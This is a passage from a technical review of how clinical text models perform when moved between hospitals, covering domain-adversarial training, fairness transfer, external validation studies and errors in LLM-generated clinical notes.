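Adding the adversary to the pretrained model raised its ROC AUC at UCLA by 0.027, about a quarter of what the model lost when transferred. Pretraining on both hospitals' unlabelled records helped about twice as much. The adversary also helped in the opposite direction, from UCLA to MIMIC-IV, where it improved ROC AUC by 3.4% and PR AUC by 4.3% in relative terms.

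The full model is still weak at UCLA, where its PR AUC was 0.294, compared with about 0.16 for random guessing. On MIMIC-IV it reached 0.637, compared with about 0.28 for guessing. The unlabelled UCLA records used in training came from the same patients as the test, so the UCLA result may not hold for patients who arrive after training.

The site head that Zhang, Chen and Bui selected for the move to UCLA had no hidden layers. A head like that detects only differences between the hospitals' average encodings. LEACE also removes those differences and is much easier to run, so it would be useful to know whether it gives a similar gain.

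*Adversarial domain adaptation for false-positive reduction in hospital-to-robotic echocardiographic screening* reports specificity (one minus the false-positive rate) instead of a ranking measure. The researchers trained a model to recognise heart attacks (myocardial infarctions) in hospital ultrasound recordings and tested it on recordings that a robot made of 15 people. Specificity was 65.7% without adaptation and 86.1% with domain-adversarial training. It rose to 89.3% when the domain head used only the normal hospital recordings, which kept differences between healthy and damaged hearts out of the comparison between hospital and robot recordings. Specificity improved for all 15 people.

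That is a large gain on a measure that matters to patients, although the shift was between two ways of recording rather than two hospitals. A hospital would also need to know how many infarctions the adapted model missed.

### Comparisons with other methods

Domain generalization methods are meant for developers who have no data from the new hospital. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) compared seven of these methods with ordinary training on pooled data. The seven didn't include domain-adversarial training. The most similar method was CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of the encodings across training sites.

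One test used two American collections of chest X-rays for training and PadChest, a collection from outside the United States, for testing. Averaged over eight findings, ordinary training reached a ROC AUC of 0.862, and all seven methods scored lower. For pneumonia alone, CORAL reached 0.756 compared with 0.718 for ordinary training, but the ordinary runs had a standard deviation of 0.053, so the difference could easily be chance. A model trained on PadChest itself reached 0.841 for pneumonia, so a hospital with enough labelled images of its own would have done better to train on those.

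They also predicted deaths in intensive care, mostly from vital signs and laboratory values from the first 48 hours, using eICU, a database that covers more than 200 American hospitals. Models trained on hospitals in the Midwest, West and Northeast did as well in the South as a model trained there, with ROC AUCs of 0.879 and 0.852. This left no loss for invariance training to recover, and putting more weight on invariance made the models worse.

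Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchy-Grounded Domains with Adaptive Granularity for Clinical Domain Generalization*, did include domain-adversarial training, on the same database. They trained on the other regions and tested on Midwestern hospitals, using diagnosis and treatment codes to predict readmissions and the diagnoses at the next visit. The figures here are percentages:

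| Training | Readmission, ROC AUC | Diagnoses, weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 51.3 | 53.9 |
| Domain-adversarial training | 54.3 | 58.4 |
| Conditional adversary | 54.0 | 57.0 |
| IRM | 58.3 | 59.2 |
| ManyDG | 60.2 | 60.6 |
| UdonCare, the paper's own method | 62.1 | 61.8 |
| Oracle | 69.3 | 63.2 |

The oracle is the same kind of encoder trained directly on data from the target hospitals. Hu and colleagues describe the test set as unseen by every model except the oracle, so the oracle's scores may be higher than a locally trained model would reach on new patients. If those scores are accepted as reported, domain-adversarial training closed 17% of the gap for readmission and 49% for diagnoses. The conditional adversary, which should handle unequal prevalence better, did slightly worse on both measures.

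The same paper reports tests within Beth Israel Deaconess, where the source and target patients differed in insurance or admission year. Domain-adversarial training closed about half of the gap in ROC AUC for predicting deaths, but only 23% and 8% of the gap for predicting readmissions. The benefit seems to depend on the task at least as much as on how much the patient groups differ, so it is risky to assume that a gain on one task will appear on another.

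UdonCare groups patients by disease, using the tree structure of the diagnosis codes, and learns a typical direction for each combination of groups. It then subtracts the part of a patient's encoding that lies along that direction, rather than the part that identifies the hospital. The arithmetic is the same as in linear erasure, but the direction varies between patients. ManyDG treats every patient as a separate domain. These were the two best methods in the comparison, and neither used hospital labels, which suggests that differences between kinds of patients mattered more than the hospital. The result warrants some caution because UdonCare's developers ran the comparison and had an incentive to tune their own method well.

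Models moved between regions of eICU without loss of performance in one paper but did little better than guessing in the other. The tasks and target regions differed, so the cause isn't certain, but the inputs may be part of it. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues suggest that ordinary training can suffice when most inputs, such as vital signs, vary little between populations. Diagnosis codes depend more on local habits. So does the list of abnormal tests in the heart failure experiment, because a test can only come back abnormal if a doctor orders it. Clinical notes are probably also among the less portable inputs.

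### Choosing a model without data from the new hospital

Developers train many versions of a model with different values of λ, learning rates and stopping points, then choose one. Without labels from the new hospital, they usually choose the version that does best on held-out patients from the original hospital. This works badly when the versions differ mainly in how well they transfer to the new hospital.

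In the heart failure results, for example, the four versions in the earlier table differ by 0.002 in ROC AUC on MIMIC-IV, where the 95% confidence interval is about ±0.013, and by 0.087 at UCLA. A developer who chose by ROC AUC on MIMIC-IV would have picked pretraining without the adversary, which scored 0.0015 higher than the full model. Choosing by PR AUC on MIMIC-IV would have been worse, because the version that scored highest had neither pretraining nor the adversary and did worst at UCLA.

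Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues studied the same problem by planting a false clue in eICU. They added a yes-or-no feature to every record. In the three training regions it agreed with the true outcome for 100%, 90% and 80% of patients, but in the South, where they tested the models, for only 10%. A group of hospitals with no recorded region served for validation, and there the clue was right half the time. They then chose among versions of each model in two ways:

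| Training | ROC AUC in the South, chosen on the training regions | ROC AUC in the South, chosen on the validation group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.305 | 0.678 |
| IRM | 0.347 | 0.733 |
| CORAL | 0.359 | 0.689 |

Held-out patients from the training regions carry the same misleading planted feature, so using them to select a model favours versions that rely on it. The feature is useless in the validation group, where those versions score badly. Selecting on the validation group instead raised the score of ordinary training by 0.37. Changing the training method while still selecting on the training regions raised it by at most 0.10. Even the best combination of training method and selection group scored well below the roughly 0.87 that ordinary training reached without the planted feature.

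A developer with several hospitals' data should therefore consider keeping one out of training and using it only to choose the model. But the validation group in this experiment was unusually good, because the researchers had set its clue midway between those of the training regions and the South. With the real X-rays, choosing the model on a separate collection lowered the ROC AUC of ordinary training from 0.862 to 0.845 across the eight findings, and from 0.718 to 0.697 for pneumonia. A validation hospital helps if it differs from the training hospitals in roughly the way the new hospital does, which nobody can check without data from the new hospital.

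Choosing the strength of λ raises the same problem. Enforcing invariance tends to reduce accuracy slightly at the training hospitals, so a choice based on those hospitals favours a weak setting, which may be close to ordinary training. Deliberately choosing a strong setting is risky, as the intensive care results show, because there may be no harmful difference to remove.

### Removing the hospital's mark from tissue images

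Zhang's pathology study helps distinguish making the hospital hard to identify from making a model work at a new hospital. It tested whether classifiers could tell two types of breast cancer apart on microscope slides from four hospitals, with 20 slides from each. All the patients were white women aged 60 to 79, so differences in age, sex or race can't explain much of the signal that identifies the hospital.

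That signal was strong enough for a small classifier trained on the output of pretrained encoders to identify the right hospital for 57% to 92% of image patches, depending on which of the 11 encoders was used. Guessing among the four equally common hospitals would give 25%. Adversarial training lowered the accuracy range to 18% to 48%. For the encoder UNI2-H, accuracy fell from 79% to 19% and ROC AUC from 0.96 to 0.51. Phikon-v2 kept much more of the signal, with accuracy falling from 92% to 48% and ROC AUC from 0.99 to 0.76.

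Accuracy in classifying the type of cancer rose or fell by at most three percentage points. ROC AUC for cancer type fell by 0.01 or 0.02 for eight of the encoders and stayed the same for the other three. Removing the hospital signal did little harm here, but the task was easier than it would be in practice because another model had already discarded every patch it couldn't match to the slide's diagnosis with at least 80% confidence, leaving about 4,000 of 40,000 patches.

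Zhang did not test the model on slides from an unseen hospital. Zhang kept patches from the same slide together when splitting the data, which prevents one kind of leak, but slides from the same four hospitals could appear in both the training and test sets. The study therefore shows that a model can lose most of its ability to identify these hospitals and still classify their slides, but not that this loss improves classification at a fifth hospital. Training on three of the hospitals and testing on the fourth would have given at least some evidence of whether it helps at a new one.

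The paper also doesn't say whether the low hospital accuracies come from the original hospital head or from a fresh classifier trained on the finished encodings. In the experiments on social media text, a fresh classifier could still recover plenty of information when the adversary's accuracy was at chance. Accuracies of 18% and 19% are below what guessing would give if the hospitals were equally common, and they could mean that the encoder has learned to cause errors in one particular head.

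### Why fairness at one hospital may not hold at the next

A model can treat patient groups equally at the hospital that tested it and unequally elsewhere. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) found this with a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs. They trained it on 12,024 cases from 17 American sites and measured how often the right condition was among its top three guesses. The largest gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on other American patients and 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

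A hypothetical example shows how this could happen with notes. Suppose the fall detector relies on the word "fell", which appears in 80% of notes about falls at Hospital A, for younger and older patients alike. Its sensitivity is 80% in both groups. Hospital B's geriatric team usually records falls on a form as "found on floor", so "fell" appears in only 40% of the notes about older patients' falls, while the notes about younger patients are like Hospital A's. The detector's sensitivity at Hospital B is therefore 80% for younger patients but 40% for older ones.

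Equalized odds, a common definition of fairness, requires the same sensitivity and the same false alarm rate in every group. According to Schrouff and colleagues, any gap in these rates stays the same when a model moves to a new site if, among patients with the same label and in the same group, the inputs have the same distribution at both sites. Neither domain-adversarial training nor a conditional adversary is designed to meet this condition, because neither compares the sites within each group.

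They also propose a way to find out whether the patients' age and sex, the frequency of skin conditions or the photographs have changed at a new site, using a small labelled sample from that site. To test whether skin conditions differ in frequency for reasons other than age and sex, they weight the patients so that age and sex match between the sites, then compare the frequencies. To compare the photographs, they also match on the condition. In the Colombian data, all three had changed. Patients were older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40. Three of the 27 diagnostic categories differed in frequency after weighting. The images also differed. For one kind of skin growth in women over 65, a typical case had five photographs in Colombia and three in the United States.

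Most repair methods assume that only one part changes. Schrouff and colleagues discuss an adversarial method with one head for the patient's group and another for the site. By their analysis, this method would keep a model fair in a task like this one only if the images had changed while the mix of patients and conditions had stayed the same.

Correcting unfairness at the first site can make it worse at the second. In their other experiment, they trained a model on the general units at Beth Israel Deaconess to predict which patients would stay in intensive care for more than three days, then tested it on the cardiac units. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups was about seven percentage points in both places, but the model did relatively badly for patients aged 45 to 64 in the general units and relatively well for them in the cardiac units. An adjustment that equalised error rates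 by age cut the accuracy gap in the general units to 0.8 points but widened it to 11.4 points in the cardiac units, because the pattern it compensated for didn't exist there.

Training methods designed to improve generalization didn't solve the problem either. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues removed patients from the eICU data so that, among those remaining in the Midwest, 80% of men had died but only 5% of women. The other training regions had similar but smaller gaps. In the South they reversed the pattern, so that 10% of men and 50% of women had died. None of the seven methods they tested improved on ordinary training in both overall performance and the gap in sensitivity between men and women. Giving the ordinary model each patient's sex as an input lowered its ROC AUC from 0.766 to 0.652 and widened the sensitivity gap, because the model could then directly use the misleading link between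 sex and death.

The test for what has changed needs enough patients in each group to detect a difference. In the intensive care data, Schrouff and colleagues compared the share of long stays among men over 65 who had a solid tumour and were receiving drugs to support their blood pressure, with 55 such patients in the general units and 16 in the cardiac units. With so few patients, finding no difference is weak evidence that the model treats the group the same way at both sites. They advise using the test to look for problems, not to certify that a relationship is stable.

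## What happened when clinical text models were tested at other hospitals

External validation means testing a finished model on data from a site that wasn't involved in building it. The results in this section show which safety properties change, and by how much, when an ordinary clinical text model is used at another hospital. A method that removes hospital-specific features, such as domain-adversarial training, would have to prevent those changes. None of the models in this section used domain-adversarial training, so their results can't show whether it works.

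### Self-harm in triage notes at two Australian hospitals

The largest of these tests is by Rozova and colleagues, who built their self-harm system on 319,288 triage notes from the Royal Melbourne Hospital from 2012 to 2017. They tested it on the same hospital's notes from the next four years, and on ten years of notes from Latrobe Regional Hospital, about 150 km outside Melbourne. One team labelled the notes from both hospitals using the same definitions, so different labelling rules probably don't explain the results.

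The system first expands shorthand, separates words that nurses ran together, and corrects spelling with a dictionary of 43,909 known errors. A classifier then uses 1,931 words and short phrases to estimate the probability of self-harm. Rozova and colleagues set the threshold at 0.32, which gave the best balance of PPV and sensitivity on the development notes, and used that threshold for every test.

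| | Melbourne, 2012–2017, held-out notes | Melbourne, 2018–2021 | Regional hospital, 2012–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 79,823 | 329,655 | 316,877 |
| ROC AUC | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| PR AUC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| PPV | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Sensitivity | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Specificity | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The system missed a larger share of self-harm notes at the regional hospital than at the original one, even though its ROC AUC was similar at both. About 5,400 of the regional notes record self-harm, and at a sensitivity of 0.73 the system missed roughly 1,450 of them. At the original sensitivity of 0.79, it would have missed about 1,130.

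Rounding also hides a change in specificity. The system wrongly flagged 227 of the held-out Melbourne notes, about 0.29% of those without self-harm. The regional figures imply a false-positive rate of about 0.5%. Both rates give a specificity that rounds to 1.0, but when more than 98% of notes are negative, the difference is enough to lower PPV noticeably.

### Why the properties changed separately

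Prevalence can't explain the drop in PPV, because self-harm was slightly more common at the regional hospital (1.7% of notes, compared with 1.4% in Melbourne). If only prevalence had changed, PPV there would have been about 0.83, but it was 0.71. Sensitivity also fell, which label shift alone can't cause, so the notes themselves must have differed.

Calibration, however, stayed good. This is the reverse of the earlier fall detector example, where lower prevalence ruined calibration and left sensitivity unchanged. A model can stay calibrated while its PPV falls because, in a perfectly calibrated model, PPV equals the average predicted probability among the flagged notes. The flagged notes at the regional hospital must therefore have had lower predicted probabilities on average, around 0.71 instead of 0.79.

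A regional hospital could therefore have relied more safely on the probabilities than on the flags, for example to choose which notes a person should read. However, this calibration result pools ten years of notes, so errors in different years could partly cancel out.

### Similar words but different cases

After the clean-up, about 75% of the distinct words in the regional hospital's notes also appeared in the development notes. The overlap was about the same for the Melbourne notes written a few years after the development notes.

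But this comparison only covers whether a word occurs at all. The classifier also depends on how often words occur and in which notes, and those frequencies differed considerably throughout the ten years. "Panadol" (a brand of paracetamol) and "etoh" (alcohol) were among the features that differed most in all 40 quarters, "taken" in 38 and "mg" in 33. Rozova and colleagues conclude that regional patients more often harmed themselves by taking medication than by injuring themselves. The regional notes were also about twice as long, so some of the extra drug names may come from fuller note-taking. Counting the methods recorded in the labelled cases would help separate the two explanations.

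"Taken", "mg" and "panadol" help identify the regional hospital, but they also describe an overdose. An adversary used to remove hospital-specific features would push the encoder to suppress these words, and so would a conditional adversary if the mix of self-harm methods differs between the hospitals.

### Results that changed from quarter to quarter

Over the ten years, the regional errors nearly cancelled out. The ratio of flags to true cases equals sensitivity divided by PPV, or 0.73/0.71, so the system overcounted self-harm by about 3%, which would be accurate enough for many public health purposes.

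The quarterly results were less reassuring. PPV dropped in early 2017 and didn't recover until early 2019. Sensitivity was mostly below the Melbourne level until mid-2015, then fell again from the second half of 2020 until the data ended. A drop in PPV alone makes the self-harm count too high, and a drop in sensitivity alone makes it too low. Health officials could therefore mistake a change in the system's errors for a change in self-harm, which matters in practice because the system already supports self-harm monitoring across Victoria.

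The regional hospital introduced a new record system around April 2019. Its notes suddenly became more similar to the development notes, and PPV recovered at about the same time. The timing doesn't prove that the new system caused the recovery, but a test on notes from 2018 would have produced a different PPV from a test on notes from late 2019.

Retraining on local notes restored performance but required many notes. When Rozova and colleagues trained the classifier only on regional notes, adding one year at a time, it needed all six years from 2012 to 2017 to reach a PR AUC of 0.85. They estimate that labeling those six years would take 6,320 person-hours, but at their stated rate of up to 20 hours per 1,000 notes, that figure matches all ten years of regional notes. Six years at the average volume would take about 3,800 hours. Choosing a new threshold would take much less work and could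 bring sensitivity back up, but it would cause even more false alarms.

### Tasks on which performance mostly held up

Radiology reports are a more favourable case. *Development and Validation of a Model to Identify Critical Brain Injuries* (Torres-Lopez, Rovenolt and colleagues, 2022) describes a program built using reports of head CT scans from Yale. The program first finds relevant terms, such as "hemorrhage" or "5 mm". It then applies hand-written rules to decide whether each of 13 kinds of finding is present, possible or absent.

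Researchers tested a two-part model on 500 radiology reports from Massachusetts General Hospital and 553 from the University of Wisconsin. The first part, which finds terms for brain injuries, performed almost as well as it had at Yale. One version found 98.8% of terms at Yale, 98.4% at Massachusetts General and 96.9% in Wisconsin. The second part, which determines whether the patient had the injury, fell from 96.4% recall to 92.8%, so the share it missed doubled. A safety claim would usually be about the second part, because a hospital wants to know whether the patient had a bleed, not whether the report mentions one. Radiologists at different hospitals use much the same terms for a brain injury, but they may vary more in how they rule one out or express doubt.

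*Automating surgical procedure extraction for society of surgeons adult cardiac surgery registry* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained to read operative notes and record which procedures the surgeon performed. The training notes came from the Cleveland Clinic's main campus. For common procedures, recall was 88% there, 92% at one satellite hospital and 88% at another. The satellites did more bypass operations and fewer valve repairs than the main campus, and some of their surgeons worked only at the satellites.

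Before training, Lee, Sharma and colleagues deleted names, addresses, automatically generated headings and every section that didn't describe the operation. This simple step removed source-specific features by hand and may have helped the model transfer, but they didn't test a version without it. They also left rare procedures out of the tests at the satellites because there were too few cases. On the main campus, the model found only about 30% of the rare procedures, so the good results at the satellites don't cover the cases it was most likely to miss.

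Combining notes with other data can help a model transfer. Marafino, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Validation of Prediction Models for Critical Care Outcomes Using Natural Language Processing*, predicted deaths among 101,196 intensive care patients at two academic hospitals and one community hospital. They trained a model at each hospital and tested it at the other two. With only the highest and lowest laboratory values and vital signs, ROC AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.87 across the six transfers. Using every measurement raised the range to 0.80–0.89. Adding common words from the notes improved every transfer and raised the range to 0.85–0.92.

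Some of those words, such as "pupils fixed", describe a patient close to death and mean the same thing at any hospital. The notes came from the first 24 hours in intensive care. About 15% of the patients who died did so in that time, so a few notes could have recorded the death itself. Marafino and colleagues repeated the analysis on patients who were still alive at 24 hours and saw similar gains.

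### Uneven transfer and local repairs

Transfer can work better in one direction than the other. Sumsion, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records*, labelled 1,400 notes from each of two Boston hospitals and trained models to detect heart failure from notes, diagnosis codes and medications. A model trained at Beth Israel Deaconess had a ROC AUC of 0.968 at Massachusetts General, compared with 0.927 in the other direction. The model trained at Massachusetts General was therefore more than twice as likely to rank a random non-case above a random case (7.3% versus 3.2%).

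The difference may have arisen because the Beth Israel Deaconess notes were harder to classify. Prevalence doesn't explain it, because 30% of the labelled notes at one hospital and 32% at the other were positive. The number of training patients doesn't explain it either, because the model that transferred less well had learned from 1,398 patients and the other from only 428.

The model also used fragments of templates. Empty square brackets before "CHF" (congestive heart failure) counted against the diagnosis, while round brackets before "congestive heart failure" counted in favour of it. These brackets often came from questionnaires about a new patient's medical history. At a third hospital whose form uses brackets differently, the same features could easily cause errors.

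Hand-written rules have similar problems, but an engineer can find and fix them more easily. Han, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Multicenter Validation of Natural Language Processing Algorithms*, applied rules that the Mayo Clinic had written for hip-replacement notes at the University of Michigan and the University of Iowa. The rules extract the surgical approach (the direction from which the surgeon reached the joint) and the fixation (whether the surgeon cemented the new parts in place).

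The original rules identified the surgical approach correctly in 96.6% of operations at Michigan, compared with 99.2% at Mayo. One reason was that the rules ignored the phrase "posterior THA precautions" (THA is total hip arthroplasty) because they treated "precautions" as a sign of uncertainty. At Michigan, the phrase meant that the surgeon had used the posterior approach. After the team corrected problems like this one, accuracy rose to 99.0%.

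Han and colleagues weren't sure whether their changes to the fixation rules would make the program worse at Mayo, so Mayo couldn't assume its safety claim covered the new version. The repaired rules also failed on some notes about keyhole hip operations. These operations don't have a surgical approach in this sense, but the program reported one in 58 of 523 cases, partly because the notes mentioned the same operating table or body landmarks.

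### Models that lost ground

Using a model in another specialty can reduce its performance as much as using it at another hospital. A University of Pennsylvania model, trained on 700 notes by epilepsy specialists, classifies from epilepsy notes whether a patient is free of seizures. Its agreement with human readers was 12 percentage points lower on specialists' notes from the University of Michigan than on those from Pennsylvania. At its own hospital, agreement was 17 points lower on general neurologists' notes than on specialists' notes, and a further 12 points lower on notes by other doctors.

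The same program also copies out the passage that says when the last seizure was or how often seizures occur. It did this almost as well on the Michigan notes as on notes from its original hospital, with agreement of 87% and 89% compared with 88% and 90%. As with the CT reports, finding the relevant words transferred better than drawing a conclusion from them.

The worst result came from a hospital that had supplied training data. *Generalization in Healthcare AI* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) studied a language model that predicts from admission notes whether a patient will return within 30 days of discharge. The test wasn't an external validation, because all four hospitals belonged to one New York health system and had contributed training notes. On new patients from the second half of 2021, ROC AUC was 0.746 at the largest hospital and 0.512 at the smallest, barely better than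 guessing.

Calibration also failed there. Expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, was 0.21 at the largest hospital and 0.42 at the smallest. An average gap of 42 percentage points would make the probabilities useless for deciding who needs extra support, and even 0.21 is poor.

An ordinary held-out test would have missed most of this. At the smallest hospital, the model's ROC AUC was 0.709 on notes randomly chosen from the training period, but 0.512 on the later test set. The later test is closer to real use because it includes only new patients. The 0.512 figure is uncertain, since the smallest hospital supplied about 2% of the training notes and a similar share of the later test set would be only about 440 notes. Still, a fall of nearly 0.20 is hard to attribute to chance alone.

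### What seems to predict transfer

The tests used different measures, so the table shows how each model changed but can't rank the models against one another.

| Task | Sites | Size of test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm in triage notes | Melbourne to regional Victoria | 316,877 notes | Sensitivity 0.79 to 0.73, PPV 0.79 to 0.71 |
| Terms in head CT reports | Yale to Massachusetts General and Wisconsin | 500 and 553 reports | Recall 98.8% to 98.4% and 96.9% |
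| Brain injuries in head CT reports | Yale to outside hospitals | Not given separately | Recall 96.4% to 92.8% |
| Common heart operations | Cleveland main campus to two satellites | About 15,000 patients at each | Recall 88% to 92% and 88% |
| Deaths in intensive care | Among three American hospitals | 101,196 patients in all | ROC AUC 0.85–0.92, compared with 0.92 for pooled training |
| Heart failure | Between two Boston hospitals | 1,400 notes from each | ROC AUC 0.927 one way and 0.968 the other, compared with 0.968 for pooled training |
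| Approach in hip replacement | Mayo to Michigan | 507 operations | Accuracy 99.2% to 96.6%, then 99.0% after repair |
| Fixation in hip replacement | Mayo to Michigan | 256 operations | Accuracy 90.7% to 95.7%, then 98.0% after repair |
| Freedom from seizures | Pennsylvania to Michigan | 100 notes | Agreement 12 points lower |
| Readmission within 30 days | Four New York hospitals, all used in training | New patients, July to December 2021 | ROC AUC 0.746 at the largest, 0.512 at the smallest |

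Models seem to transfer better when the text is narrow and standardised. CT reports and operative notes cover a limited subject in a fairly stable vocabulary, and a trained reader at either hospital would usually extract the same answer from them. Triage notes are short, written in a hurry, and cover every reason people come to an emergency department. The Utah influenza program also fits this pattern. It looked for a wide range of findings and missed many more of them in Pittsburgh.

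The kind of label probably matters too. A CT report states whether the radiologist saw a bleed, while an admission note can't contain everything that affects readmission, such as the care a patient will receive at home. The models for death in intensive care also predicted a future event, but they used laboratory values and vital signs, and hospitals don't differ in how they label death.

Belonging to the same health system doesn't reliably predict whether a model will work at another hospital. The cardiac surgery model did well at satellite hospitals, while the readmission model failed within its own system. Sharing a record system doesn't determine how well a model transfers either. In the intensive care study, the community hospital and one of the academic hospitals both used the Epic record system, and transfers between them had ROC AUCs of 0.88 and 0.89. Transfers between the two academic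 hospitals, whose data came from different record systems, reached 0.90 and 0.92. Because the study included only three hospitals, this is weak evidence that the type of hospital matters more than the software.

Similar prevalence doesn't guarantee transfer either, as the Boston and Australian results show.

Comparing unlabelled text gave false reassurance in two of these studies. Notes from the different Australian hospitals shared as much vocabulary as notes from two periods at the same hospital. In New York, Rahman and colleagues found that notes from all four hospitals were nearly equally predictable to the language model, including notes from the hospital where the predictions failed. But at Pennsylvania, the epilepsy program was right more often on notes that resembled its training notes. Comparing text may therefore help a hospital choose which notes to check first, but it can't replace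 checking them.

### Whether varied training data or larger models solve the problem

Training on more hospitals, as is often suggested, exposes a model to more kinds of notes, but a small hospital's notes can still have little influence on the finished model. The New York model learned from several hospitals, and its language training covered 7.2 million notes, but nearly all of the labelled notes came from the two largest hospitals.

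Rahman and colleagues tried to correct this by finding notes from the other hospitals whose encodings closely resembled those of notes from the two smallest. This gave each small hospital more than 100,000 labelled notes for training. On the later patients, ROC AUC fell slightly at both, from 0.699 to 0.679 and from 0.512 to 0.500. Training on only each hospital's own few thousand notes instead raised ROC AUC to 0.716 and 0.572, and cut calibration error from 0.27 to 0.08 and from 0.42 to 0.22. Adversarial methods may have the same problem, because they also assume that notes with similar encodings should get similar predictions.

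The Australian results support the same conclusion. Adding six years of regional notes to the Melbourne notes made the training set larger and more varied, but the PR AUC was at most 0.81, compared with 0.85 for training on regional notes alone. The comparison isn't exact, because Rozova and colleagues measured the two figures by cross-validation on different sets of notes.

Evidence on larger models is thin and mixed. Torres-Lopez and colleagues tested two versions of their term finder in Wisconsin. Recall fell by 0.6 points for the version built on a pretrained transformer, the kind of network behind LLMs, and by 1.9 points for the other. In the heart failure study, logistic regression on counts of words and codes reached a ROC AUC of 0.968 on the two hospitals combined, compared with 0.866 for a model using encodings from RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer. However, Sumsion and colleagues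 didn't adapt RoBERTa to clinical notes, so it could probably do better.

All of these models are small by current standards. The New York model has 109 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the smallest Llama 2 model in the earlier experiments on drug-abuse notes. Those experiments didn't test the models at a new hospital. The results therefore don't establish how current LLMs behave when they are used at a different hospital.

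### What accuracy leaves out

Many of these studies report measures that are of little use for judging harm. Marafino and colleagues report sensitivity, PPV and calibration only for models trained on all three hospitals together, and only ROC AUC for transfers between hospitals. The CT and cardiac surgery studies report recall at outside hospitals, but they combine many findings into one figure, so a serious failure on one finding could go unnoticed.

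The hip-replacement results show how a single accuracy figure can be misleading. On the Michigan test set, the original rules got the fixation right in 95.7% of operations. But surgeons had used no cement in 226 of the 256 operations, so a program that always output "uncemented" would have been right 88% of the time. In the other 30 operations, the surgeon had cemented only one part. The original rules identified 23 of these (77%), and the repaired rules identified 26.

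At Iowa, the repaired rules classified fixation with 98% accuracy on 50 test notes. The surgeon had used no cement in 49 of those operations, and the rules got the remaining one wrong. Always answering "no cement" would have been just as accurate, and one case is too few to estimate how often the rules would misclassify operations that used cement.

A score can also rise because the task has become easier. When the epilepsy program looked for seizure frequency in notes by doctors outside neurology, its overall score improved by 0.12. Only 7% of those notes stated a frequency, compared with 36% of the specialists' notes, and the program was good at recognising when there was nothing to find. When notes from outside the specialty did state the seizure frequency or the date of the last seizure, the program was worse at finding it than in the specialists' notes.

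## Generative language models at different hospitals

A hospital can now rent a large language model from a vendor instead of training its own clinical text model. The vendor usually runs the model, so the hospital sends and receives text but has no access to the model's weights or encodings. Without this access, the hospital cannot use domain-adversarial training, which changes the encoder's weights, or LEACE, which edits the encodings.

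A hospital can edit the text it sends to a model, for instance by deleting misleading headings. A hospital with its own hardware could instead download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the parameters, and train it with a site head. However, Hospital B wants discharge summaries in its own format, with its own headings and abbreviations, and the site head would remove some of the features the model needs to write them.

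### Prompts and retrieved records as part of the system

Suppose Hospitals A and B buy the same summary tool, running the same model, and each uses it for the 78-year-old woman who fell and hit her head. Hospital A's triage note says "On apix", and its full medication list is in a separate table that the tool doesn't fetch. The draft summary describes the head injury but leaves out her blood thinner, the main reason the injury is dangerous. Hospital B's template spells out "apixaban 5 mg twice daily", and the summary includes it.

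| Part of the system | How it can differ between hospitals | An error that could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | One hospital asks for half a page, another for every active problem | The summary drops a drug |
| Input text | Templates, abbreviations, copied passages | The summary repeats an old mistake |
| Retrieved records | Which notes, tables and dates the tool fetches | A result is missing or belongs to someone else |
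| Model version and settings | Vendors update customers at different times | The same chart gives a different summary |

*Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* reports that changing the prompt considerably improved the notes that LLMs drafted from ward rounds, but the same prompt gave different results in different models. A hospital therefore can't assume that a prompt tested with one model will be safe with another. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* notes that most safety benchmarks test only one base model in one kind of deployment. It also cites work on retrieval by Klang and colleagues, in which six LLMs made 1.2 million calls to record-system tools and frequently failed to detect mismatched patient identities.

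How the input is written can matter too. In Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, an account of a separate study of false medical advice, the researcher Eyal Klang explains that models can accept a made-up recommendation in a discharge note because they treat confident medical language as true. Copied errors, which were common in the intensive care notes that Grattan and colleagues checked, are worded as confidently as correct entries. A summary tool could therefore pass on more errors at a hospital whose notes contain more copied text, even if it invents nothing.

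A safety claim about a vendor's model should therefore specify the model version, the prompt, the settings and the records the tool retrieves. If Hospital B changes any of these, it is using a different system from the one Hospital A tested, just as it would be if it changed a classifier's threshold.

### Omissions and fabrications in generated notes

A generated note has no fixed list of labels to check against, so reviewers count omissions and fabrications instead of calculating sensitivity and PPV. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from LLM-written notes across 18 experimental set-ups. They found a fabrication rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%, and judged 44% of the fabrications serious enough to affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

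Two hospitals can have the same rate of fabrication per sentence but different shares of notes that contain one. If 1.47% of sentences contain a fabrication and the errors are independent, a note of 10 sentences has a 14% chance of containing at least one, and a note of 40 sentences has a 45% chance. A hospital that asks for longer notes would get more notes with errors, even though the model is no less accurate per sentence. Its doctors would also have more text to check.

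Studies of ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note, find both fabrications and omissions. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products for primary care. None was consistently free of errors, and all six left something out at least once. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes a trial in one medical group, where doctors audited a random selection of their own notes and found that fabrications and omissions were infrequent. The true omission rate could be higher, because doctors may not notice that a detail is missing if they have forgotten it themselves.

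The first of these studies compares products and the second covers a single medical group, so neither can separate the effect of the hospital from the effect of the tool. That would require two hospitals using the same version of the same scribe, and reviewers applying the same rules to both sets of notes. The trial in the medical group also points to another obstacle, which is that outside testers have to rely on the models' output because the models are proprietary and vary between products.

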